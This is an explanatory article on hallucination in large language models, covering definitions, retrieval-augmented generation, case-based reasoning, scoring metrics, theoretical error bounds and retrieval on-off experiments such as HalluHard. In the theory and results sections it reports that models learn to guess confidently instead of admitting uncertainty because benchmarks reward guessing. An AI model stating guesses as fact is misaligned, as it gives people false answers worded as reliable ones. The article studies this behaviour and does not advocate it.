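# Do retrieved examples and past cases reduce hallucination in large language models?

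## What hallucination, retrieval and case-based reasoning are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. When these models answer questions, summarize documents or hold conversations, they sometimes produce false statements worded as confidently as true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. A common remedy is to give the model reference material along with the question, so that less of the answer has to come from training. This material may be passages from documents, sample problems with their solutions, or records of how people settled similar problems before. It can also introduce new errors, because the material may be wrong or irrelevant, or the model may misread it.

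### Why fluent text can be false

Everything a model receives before it answers makes up its context: the question, any instructions, any documents, and the earlier turns of a conversation. From that context the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* is the product of these steps:

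$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

No step in the loop checks whether a statement is true. The probabilities come from training, when developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) until its predictions fit a vast body of text. That text has no labels for true and false, as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, and a sentence with the wrong date reads just as well as one with the right date. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

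Fluent writing also makes the mistake harder for readers to notice. Older statistical models often wrote obvious nonsense, so their errors were easy to catch (Alansari and Luqman, 2025, *Large Language Models Hallucination*).

### False about the world, or unfaithful to the text

An answer can be factually wrong, or it can depart from the text the model was given to work from, and either failure can happen without the other.

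Early research on summarization focused mostly on departures from the source text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source document, even if that part was true. In one example, a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London didn't give the year of the election. A model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, a detail that was true but unfaithful to the article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was both unfaithful and false. An answer can also be faithful and false, for example if a leaflet misprints a date and the model copies it exactly. Many errors are both unfaithful and false. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article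 reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the agency rejected it.

Maynez and colleagues divide unfaithful statements into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the source does not contain.

The same sentence can be a hallucination by one standard and not by the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose context states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that the word has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as true, how much of it the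 model can view, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Retrieval changes the second of these by giving the model more to view. A companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), applies the definition to artificial worlds whose facts the researchers fully control, so it can separate errors about what is in view from errors about what came earlier.

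Other researchers define hallucination differently. In *HalluHard*, a benchmark of long answers with citations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) limit the term to claims that neither the model's training nor its documents support. They exclude faulty reasoning (such as 1 + 1 = 3) and search engine failures. The broadest usage, close to that of Alansari and Luqman, covers any statement a model presents as fact that is either false or unsupported by its sources. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

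### Retrieval-augmented generation

Suppose that a customer of an appliance maker (both invented) writes to the company's chatbot:

> The pump in my dishwasher failed 26 months after I bought it. I installed the machine myself. Does the warranty cover the repair?

If its context contains nothing more, the model answers closed-book, meaning from what it learned in training. Two-year warranties are common, so it is likely to give a polite, specific reply that coverage ran out two months ago, which is wrong for this company.

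Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection for relevant text and places it in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder, itself a small language model, turned each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an index stored the vectors. A second encoder turned each question into a vector. The system then scored the chunks against the question, took the top *k* (5 or 10 during training), and passed each one, joined to the question, to the model that writes the answer.

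That way of scoring is called embedding similarity. Two texts score high when their vectors point in similar directions, even if they share no words. Keyword search, the older alternative, scores a passage by the query words it contains and usually gives rare words more weight. In the dishwasher example, a keyword search for "pump" could miss a policy that mentions only "parts". Embedding similarity is more likely to find that policy, but it may also return the warranty for a similar machine.

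Lewis and colleagues wrote the probability of an answer as a sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The first factor is the weight the retriever assigns to passage *z* for this question. The second is the probability that the generator produces the answer with *z* in the context. Suppose the search returns two passages, the dishwasher warranty with weight 0.8 and the toaster warranty with weight 0.2. The generator produces the correct answer with probability 0.9 from the dishwasher passage and 0.1 from the toaster passage. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Swapping the two weights lowers it to 0.26, even though the generator hasn't changed.

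A second version of the formula lets each token draw on a different passage, so that one answer can combine several. Most systems now put all the retrieved passages into one prompt and generate once, without computing the sum. They still separate retrieval from generation, and *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds a third component, which integrates the retrieved text with the knowledge in the model's parameters. Those parameters always influence the answer, and Lewis and colleagues found that their system sometimes answered correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

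For the dishwasher, a good search adds this to the prompt:

This dishwasher warranty covers parts for 36 months and labor for 24 months from the date of purchase. It excludes faults caused by incorrect installation.

Now the model can reply that the company will supply a pump and the customer will pay for the fitting, provided that the installation did not cause the fault. The reply needs this condition because the context does not include the cause of the pump's failure. Researchers call a context sufficient when it holds enough information to support a definite answer, and this one falls just short. If the search had instead returned the toaster's 12-month warranty, and the chatbot had applied that term to the dishwasher, the result would be a retrieval-induced hallucination, which is an unsupported statement that the model took from the retrieved material.

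### Worked examples

A worked example, also called a demonstration, is a sample problem with its answer, placed in the prompt to show the model how to respond. Putting a few of them there is known as few-shot prompting. The appliance maker might write one by hand:

> Question: My toaster stopped heating after 14 months. Can I get a new one?
> Answer: Your toaster's warranty lasted 12 months from purchase, so it has expired. We can repair it at our standard rate.

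A model can learn the form of a good reply from this example: name the term, compare it with the age of the machine, state the result, and offer a next step. But the example contains no information about dishwashers, and the model may also copy its figure of 12 months, which does not belong in the answer to this customer.

The examples can vary with the question. A system can store solved problems and insert those most similar to the new one into the prompt. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes a code-writing system that retrieves pairs of task descriptions and working Python programs and presents them as demonstrations. This use of worked examples overlaps with case-based reasoning, a much older method.

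### Case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning, or CBR, solves a new problem by finding similar past ones and adapting their solutions. The standard account, *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), gives the example of a doctor whose patient reminds them of someone with similar symptoms treated two weeks earlier. The doctor then uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment as a starting point. The method grew out of Roger Schank's work on how people are reminded of earlier situations. The first CBR system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Other early systems, inspired by lawyers' use of precedent, used past cases to build arguments for both sides of a dispute.

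A case is a stored past problem with its facts and its recorded outcome, the decision or solution on file. In the appliance maker's archive, one of them reads:

> In claim 4471, the pump in an owner-installed dishwasher failed at 28 months. A technician inspected the machine and found no installation fault. The customer received a free pump and paid for labor.

Aamodt and Plaza's cycle has four steps. First, the system retrieves the most similar case, here claim 4471, which matches on the product, the part, the approximate age and the installation. Second, it reuses the old solution as a draft for the new customer: a free pump and paid labor. Third, someone revises the draft by testing it in the real world or asking an expert to judge it, then repairing it if it fails. A technician had inspected the earlier machine, but nobody has inspected this one yet. Suppose a technician now visits and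 finds that the customer kinked the drain hose, which burned out the pump. The draft fails, and the company declines the claim. Fourth, the system retains the new case. The archive now holds two very similar claims with opposite outcomes, and the inspection report distinguishes them.

The past claim shows how staff applied the rule to a particular machine, which the policy document does not. But a recorded outcome can be wrong. If the clerk on claim 4471 had forgotten that labor coverage ends at 24 months, the file would show free labor, and a model that followed the file would repeat the mistake.

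Hatalis and colleagues restate the cycle for language models. They represent a case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and metadata such as its date and origin, retrieve every case whose similarity to the new problem passes a threshold, and let the model adapt the retrieved cases. CBR-RAG, one framework in their review, has CBR in its name but uses only the retrieval step, so it is RAG with a collection of cases instead of documents. A system that only retrieves never tests its solutions or learns from its failures, the two steps on which Aamodt and Plaza based their claim that CBR is a way of learning.

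### Conversations

In a conversation, the context also includes the model's own earlier answers. If the chatbot told the customer in its first reply that parts coverage lasts 24 months, that sentence is still in the context when it writes its third, and the model may repeat it or reason from it. This is called self-conditioning. Fan and colleagues suspect it when the same false citation reappears later in a dialogue.

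Multi-turn consistency means that the answers in a conversation agree with one another and with the facts established earlier, unless there is good reason to change them. A model that never changed an answer would sometimes be wrong. For example, if the customer mentions in the fourth message that the dishwasher is in a café, and the policy covers only household use, the chatbot should reverse its earlier answer.

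### How researchers count hallucinations

Long answers usually mix truth and error, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore broke each answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information apiece, and checked every one against a chosen source. For biographies they chose Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{atomic facts that the source supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in } y}$$

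averaged over the prompts that the model did not decline. The score records support from a particular source, so an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact and a truth missing from Wikipedia counts as a mistake.

A claim with a citation can fail in two ways. A reference failure occurs when the cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it. A content-grounding failure, which is harder to notice, occurs when the source does not say what the answer attributes to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that a question set named SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites a real paper, with the right authors and year, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. They count a claim as a hallucination if it fails in either way, and they calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims that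 the checker extracted and could verify.

The alternative is to flag the whole response if it contains any error. Fan and colleagues do this for computer code, because a function that looks invented in isolation may be defined a few lines earlier in the same answer. Counting responses gives very different error rates from counting claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then a response with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims by its model o3 were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. The second figure would be higher if it also counted responses with only minor errors.

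Checking claims by hand is slow. The two graduate students whom Fan and colleagues recruited needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims, and they disagreed on 7.5% of the judgments about content. Most studies now use a second language model as the judge. The judge in *HalluHard*, which searches the web and reads the cited sources, matched the students' agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content judgments, in a sample of ten responses from a single field. A difference of two or three points between systems could easily come from the judge.

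Abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know, should be counted separately from correct and wrong answers. Suppose the warranty chatbot answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. The company then instructs it to decline when unsure. It now declines 50 of those questions, 25 that it would have answered correctly and 25 that it would have answered wrongly.

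| | Answers everything | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 9% |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 40 |

Every version of the hallucination rate has dropped, though the chatbot has no more information about warranties than before. Customers have lost 25 good answers along with the 25 bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which none of the rates measure.

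The last two rows follow the definitions of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test by the firm Artificial Analysis. They sort answers into four bins. To a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct, "28.0" incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number in each bin,

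$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score also has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their first test.

A model can also abstain within a long answer, though less noticeably, by including only safe claims. Min and colleagues state that a response with fewer facts can score higher. Fan and colleagues try to limit this effect by sampling five claims from each response, which stops long responses from dominating the total. But a response with five safe claims still scores better than one that adds ten riskier claims, even when most of those are correct and useful.

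Accuracy alone misleads in the opposite direction, because it treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA and found that they answered 22% and 24% of the questions correctly, but the first was wrong on 26% and the second on 75%. Error rates also depend on the denominator. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. This means it is wrong on about 12% of all questions, or about 57% of those it fails to get right. Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate by the second measure, at 4%.

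## Theory: why retrieved material should help, and when it cannot

The OpenAI paper on hallucination, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, formalizes the contrast between spelling and birthdays in theorems about how often a model must err. The theorems apply to any text a model receives, including search results, so their assumptions help to show where retrieval can reduce errors.

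### Writing a true answer is at least as hard as recognizing one

Imagine a test made of statements from two piles. One pile holds valid statements like those in the training data, and the other holds plausible errors picked at random. For each statement, the test-taker has to name the pile. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement: count a statement as accepted if its probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The paper calls the task Is-It-Valid, and proves that a model that does badly on it will make roughly twice as many errors when it writes:

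$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model's response is an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items it misclassifies. |V<sub>c</sub>| and |E<sub>c</sub>| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses to a prompt *c*. δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model assigns to the responses it accepts with their total probability in the training data.

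The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If it accepts an error, that error has a probability above the threshold, so the model will write it at least that often. If it rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must still put about as much total probability on the responses it rejects as the training data does. The valid responses among them can account for very little of that probability, since each falls below the threshold, so the rest must be on errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

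A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The middle term is therefore 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model that misclassified 20% of the test items would give a false birthday at least 39% of the time.

The theorem assumes that training data has no errors and that prompts come from the same distribution as in training. The researchers expect errors in real data to make matters worse. The theorem holds for any base model (one trained only to predict text), but the bound is informative only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and δ is small. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small. If a model placed too much total probability on the responses it accepts, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce them.

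How badly a model does on facts without a pattern depends on which of them the training data happened to include. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem: the share of observations that have turned up exactly once is roughly the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already used it to show that calibrated models must invent some facts, whatever their architecture. The later paper adds prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". With *N* training examples, of which a share sr are answers to questions that occur only once, it proves that with at least 99% probability

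$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

If 20% of the birthdays in training occur once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, before correcting for sample size. After the correction, the minimum error rate is about 18% with a hundred million examples but only about 8% with one million, even with δ at zero. In either case, the model should get Einstein's birthday right, because it occurs many times.

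### Scoring that rewards guessing

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. The researchers' counterexample is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it declines to answer far more often than such replies appear in the training text. Developers could push their models in this direction after the first stage of training.

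The paper blames benchmarks for the fact that they have not gone further. When a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The proposed repair is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right then expects

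$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive exactly when *q* is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points.

### What retrieval changes

In the example of the customer with the broken dishwasher pump, a closed-book model would do no better than chance at telling the valid statement "parts are covered for 36 months" from the invalid one "parts are covered for 24 months". With the policy in its context, the model can read the answer, so its error rate on the Is-It-Valid test falls, and the floor on hallucination falls with it. The floor based on facts seen once no longer applies, because it assumes that nothing in the prompt reveals the answer.

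Retrieval does not fix errors that have causes other than missing information. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The question already contained the word, so a search would have added nothing. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, reached the correct count of one by reasoning through the word letter by letter.

The assumption of clean data also becomes harder to satisfy, because the collection that the system searches can contain errors of its own. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. By that standard, a model that reproduced a misprinted warranty would have made no error. Prompts full of search results may also differ from anything in training, and the paper lists unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error.

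Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI accepts that studies have found fewer hallucinations with RAG, but says that benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong still reward guessing when the search doesn't return a clear answer. If the search returns a toaster warranty when the question was about a different product, a model that has learned to guess will still give a number of months, and it can take that number from the wrong warranty.

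### A break-even condition

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often it finds what the question needs. Let *p* be the probability that the context is sufficient. Let *a* be the error rate with sufficient context, *b* the error rate with insufficient context, and *c* the closed-book error rate on the same questions. Averaging over the two situations, retrieval reduces errors when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;<\; c$$

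or, as long as *b* is larger than *a*, when

$$p \;>\; \frac{b-c}{b-a}$$

As an invented example, let *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3. If the search finds sufficient context 80% of the time, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, less than half the closed-book rate. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, the rate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32, and the company would have done slightly better without retrieval. Retrieval breaks even when the search succeeds about 44% of the time.

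Whether retrieval helps depends mainly on *b*. If a poor search result did no harm, *b* would be no higher than *c*, and retrieval would help at any success rate, provided that *a* was lower than *c*. But a poor passage can be worse than none, either because the model takes a wrong answer from it or because the model becomes less likely to decline. A system that recognized insufficient context could limit this harm by ignoring the context and answering closed-book, or by usually declining to answer. Usually declining might bring *b* down to 0.1.

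| Error rate (illustrative) | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Retrieval | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Retrieval, but closed-book when context is insufficient | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Retrieval, but usually declining when context is insufficient | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The last row looks best partly because it leaves many questions unanswered. At *p* = 0.4, the system would decline most of the 60% of questions for which the search did not find enough information, including some it could have answered correctly from memory. The row above it assumes that the closed-book error rate is also 0.3 on those questions. That is probably optimistic, because facts that are hard to find in a collection are often rare in the training data.

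For similar reasons, measuring *a* and *b* once is not enough to predict what a better search engine would achieve. The additional questions it covers may be harder than those already covered. Fetching twenty passages instead of five raises the chance that one of them contains the answer, but it also surrounds that passage with more irrelevant text, which may raise *a*.

*Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) makes a similar but more formal calculation. It bounds the expected error separately for successful and failed retrieval, then combines the two bounds using the probability of failure. But the system it analyzes uses the retrieved data to adjust the model's parameters, so the bounds do not apply to retrieved material that is only added to a prompt.

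### Missing facts and missing inferences

Even when the retrieved context is sufficient, the model still has to use it correctly. The definition of hallucination by Liu and colleagues helps to separate this task from what retrieval does. They define hallucination as inaccurate modeling of a chosen reference world, and they judge each claim against that world as true, false or unknown.

Retrieval gives the model access to more of the reference world, but the model can still misread what is retrieved. In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the search returns an article explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model ignores this and replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in the country. The capital and its location are false. The population is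 unknown, so that claim would not count as a hallucination under the definition used here, though it would under definitions that include unsupported claims.

Liu and colleagues expect retrieval to help most when the reference world lies outside the model and consists mainly of separate facts, such as prizewinners or opening dates. They expect it to help little when the answer has to be inferred. For example, a document is unlikely to settle whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. The same applies to a program's state while it runs, where what matters is what the code does next. They also argue that abstention has a similar limit. An agent that has failed to notice the "Submit" button on a web page can avoid a false statement by admitting that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still won't have submitted the form.

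Their position paper argues for this division but doesn't measure it. Some evidence comes from *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of how training and retrieval interact. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, retrieval helped mostly when a passage supplied one concrete item such as a year, a number or a name. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, passages retrieved using only the question were usually unnecessary and often distracting. The models in these comparisons had only 136 million and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may benefit more from a passage.

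The division between facts and inferences is blurred because people write their inferences down. The warranty policy does not settle whether a particular kinked hose counts as the customer's fault, but an old claim file may show that a technician and a clerk once worked it out. A system that retrieves the file gets their inference, but whether it holds for the new customer depends on how similar the two situations are.

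### When similar problems have similar solutions

Case-based reasoning depends on similar problems having similar solutions. A review by Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, reports that this has been shown to hold on average in simple scenarios, and that experience supports it in many practical fields. An average is a weak guarantee for any one customer. Anthony and Ratsaby, in *A probabilistic approach to case-based inference*, describe a stricter version by the computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier, who asked how different the solutions can be, at worst, for two problems with similarity α:

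$$\sigma(\alpha) = \inf_{\text{sim}(x,x')=\alpha} \text{sim}(y,y')$$

The appliance maker's archive holds two very similar dishwasher claims with opposite outcomes. That one pair brings σ close to zero at very high similarity, which eliminates the worst-case guarantee. Useful guarantees therefore have to be about probabilities.

The best known dates from 1967, when Thomas Cover and Peter Hart analyzed the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the outcome of the most similar stored case. Let *R*\* be the error rate of the best possible rule that uses the same recorded facts. With two possible outcomes and an unlimited supply of cases, the error rate of copying satisfies

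$$R^* \;\le\; R_{\text{NN}} \;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

Suppose the company correctly pays 90% of claims that look alike on paper and correctly rejects the rest. The best rule is to pay them all, which is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited past cases, the nearest one has practically the same recorded facts as the new claim, so it also has a 90% chance of having been paid, independent of the right outcome for the new claim. Copying its outcome is wrong whenever the two outcomes differ, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the recorded facts always determined the outcome, copying would never fail.

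Cover and Hart assumed some conditions on how the cases were distributed. Devroye (1981) showed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that the guarantee holds without them. It still requires that old and new cases come independently from the same distribution, and real archives are finite. In Gao, Yang and Zhou's (2016) *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, the extra error allowed for a finite archive shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/(*d*+1)</sup>, where *n* is the number of cases and *d* the number of features describing each one. With ten features, halving this extra error takes 2,048 times as many cases.

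A poor similarity measure can cause errors in two ways. It may leave out a fact that matters. If the files don't record what the technician found, *R*\* is high, and adding more claims won't lower it. Or it may include the right facts but give them too little weight, so that in a finite archive the nearest case resembles the new one in the wrong respects. A report that found an installation fault and one that found none may differ by only a word or two, and an encoder may give them almost the same vector. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that several researchers doubt whether the most similar case is even the easiest to adapt. Experiments on language models have since tested whether similarity predicts which cases do harm.

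Wrongly recorded outcomes weaken the guarantee further. Gao and colleagues suppose that each recorded outcome has the same chance τ of being reversed. When the facts fully determine the right answer, copying the nearest case then errs at exactly the rate τ, however large the archive grows. If *R*\* and τ are both 10%, the error rate lies between 18% and 26%. Taking a majority vote among many similar cases fixes this, because random mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out. The error rate approaches *R*\* as the archive and the number of cases consulted grow.

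Voting can fail when the mistakes mostly go in one direction. Suppose the company properly pays 60% of a certain type of claim, but clerks record 30% of those payments as refusals and never make the opposite mistake. Only 42% of the files then show a payment, so a majority vote tends to predict refusal, which is the wrong answer for 60% of these claims. A larger archive makes that prediction more certain. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) constructs an example in which one-sided errors of this kind mislead the vote on a third of all problems. A modified voting rule recovers the right answers there, so the vote can be corrected when the errors follow a regular pattern.

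An archive can also become less useful over time. Leake and Wilson (1999) distinguish two requirements, that similar problems have similar solutions and that new problems resemble the stored ones, and warn that either can stop holding as users, tasks or the environment change. If the appliance maker shortens its parts coverage, thousands of correctly recorded claims immediately become bad precedents. If it starts to sell ovens, the closest match for an oven claim may be a dishwasher claim.

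All of these results describe a rule that copies an answer or counts votes. A language model instead generates its answer from the text of the case. That answer might reflect the fact that claim 4471 included an inspection and the new customer has had none, or it might repeat the recorded outcome anyway, and no theorem here predicts which. The break-even condition also can't be used to work out the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *p*. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, derives an upper limit on the hallucination rate from a model's record on checked examples plus a penalty for its complexity. He calls the limit mostly conceptual because the penalty is hard to compute for a large network. Researchers have to measure these rates by giving the same model the same questions with and without the retrieved material.

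## Experiments that switch retrieval on and off

In the notation of the break-even condition, these experiments compare the closed-book error rate *c* with the overall error rate after retrieval, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Kurt Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research added document retrieval to chatbots. Human raters found substantially fewer invented facts in these chatbots' replies than in replies from chatbots without retrieval.

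Later results fit that finding for short questions with a single undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview, an OpenAI model with web search, answers 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and that GPT-5 Thinking with search answers 95.1% correctly. Two other OpenAI models had answered fewer than a quarter correctly without search. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are probably faulty, so there is little room for further improvement.

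Small models seem to benefit too, but some comparisons change more than the retrieval. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, put 650 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, both alone and inside a retrieval pipeline. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, then compared the answers. The pipeline's win rate was 83.7% on questions about who held a position between two dates, and 78.0% on numerical facts about the world. The pipeline keeps the model's first answer if it passes a confidence check. Otherwise it searches trusted archives and then the open web, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer, checks each claim against the evidence, and apologizes if too little of the answer is supported. Any of these steps, not only the retrieval, could have produced the wins. The pipeline also tended to answer questions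 that rest on a false premise as if the premise were true.

### A harder test

HalluHard (Fan and colleagues, February 2026) is a cleaner comparison on harder material. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the law questions come from an earlier evaluation of legal research tools. One asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic on trial for assault had told him or her the night before that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the medical questions from official treatment guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of these papers were obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half were famous (more than 1,000). The papers and guidelines all date from 2023 or earlier, so the models' training data probably included many of them. A model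 without retrieval therefore has some chance of answering the research and medical questions correctly, but it has to recall details that few web pages repeat.

After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question in the role of the user, so every conversation contains three answers. Except for coding questions, each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

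The judge is also built on GPT-5-mini. It extracts only claims that have a citation. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of web searches, opens web pages and PDFs in full, and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then checks whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it supports everything the claim attributes to it. An admission of uncertainty does not count as a hallucination. In coding, the judge flags a whole response if it finds one package, installation command or function that does not exist.

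To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and checked five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. In coding, they used all 200 questions and checked 600 responses.

The two graduate students checked the judge only on research questions. In law, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content, though reviewing existing verdicts tends to raise agreement.

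These rates count unsupported claims as hallucinations even when the claims are true, such as a correct medical fact attributed to the wrong guideline. A closed-book model has to produce its citations from memory, so it can do badly on this measure even when much of what it writes is true.

### Results with web search on and off

Only two models have results in both conditions. The judge couldn't open the links that Google's Gemini models returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

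| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine, where both models did worst without search. The averages are only a rough summary because they give equal weight to three rates measured per claim and one measured per response.

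In two of the eight comparisons by field, search did not reduce hallucination. Opus's hallucination rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% in coding, and GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% in law. Both increases could be chance. With 600 responses in each condition, sampling error alone could move the coding difference by about five points either way, and with some 1,500 claims, it could move the law difference by more than three. GPT-5.2's closed-book rate in law also varied between 25.7% and 33.5% depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, a much larger difference than search made.

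It is safer to conclude that these two combinations of model and field showed none of the large gains found elsewhere. The fields themselves are unlikely to explain this, because search halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in coding and lowered Opus's rate in law by 12 points. Opus made errors in 20 more coding responses with search than without it, and 13 of those were in Elixir, the least widely used of the four programming languages. GPT-5.2 improved with search in all four languages.

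Such uneven results may arise because the models do not always search when they should. Fan and colleagues used the default settings, which generally let the model decide whether to search. Their separate closed-book test of 350 short questions suggests why a model might not search when it needs to. The models were more likely to guess, rather than decline to answer, when an artwork or paper was real but obscure than when the researchers had made it up, perhaps because traces of the real works appeared in the training data. Slight familiarity with a paper may likewise lead a model to answer without looking it up.

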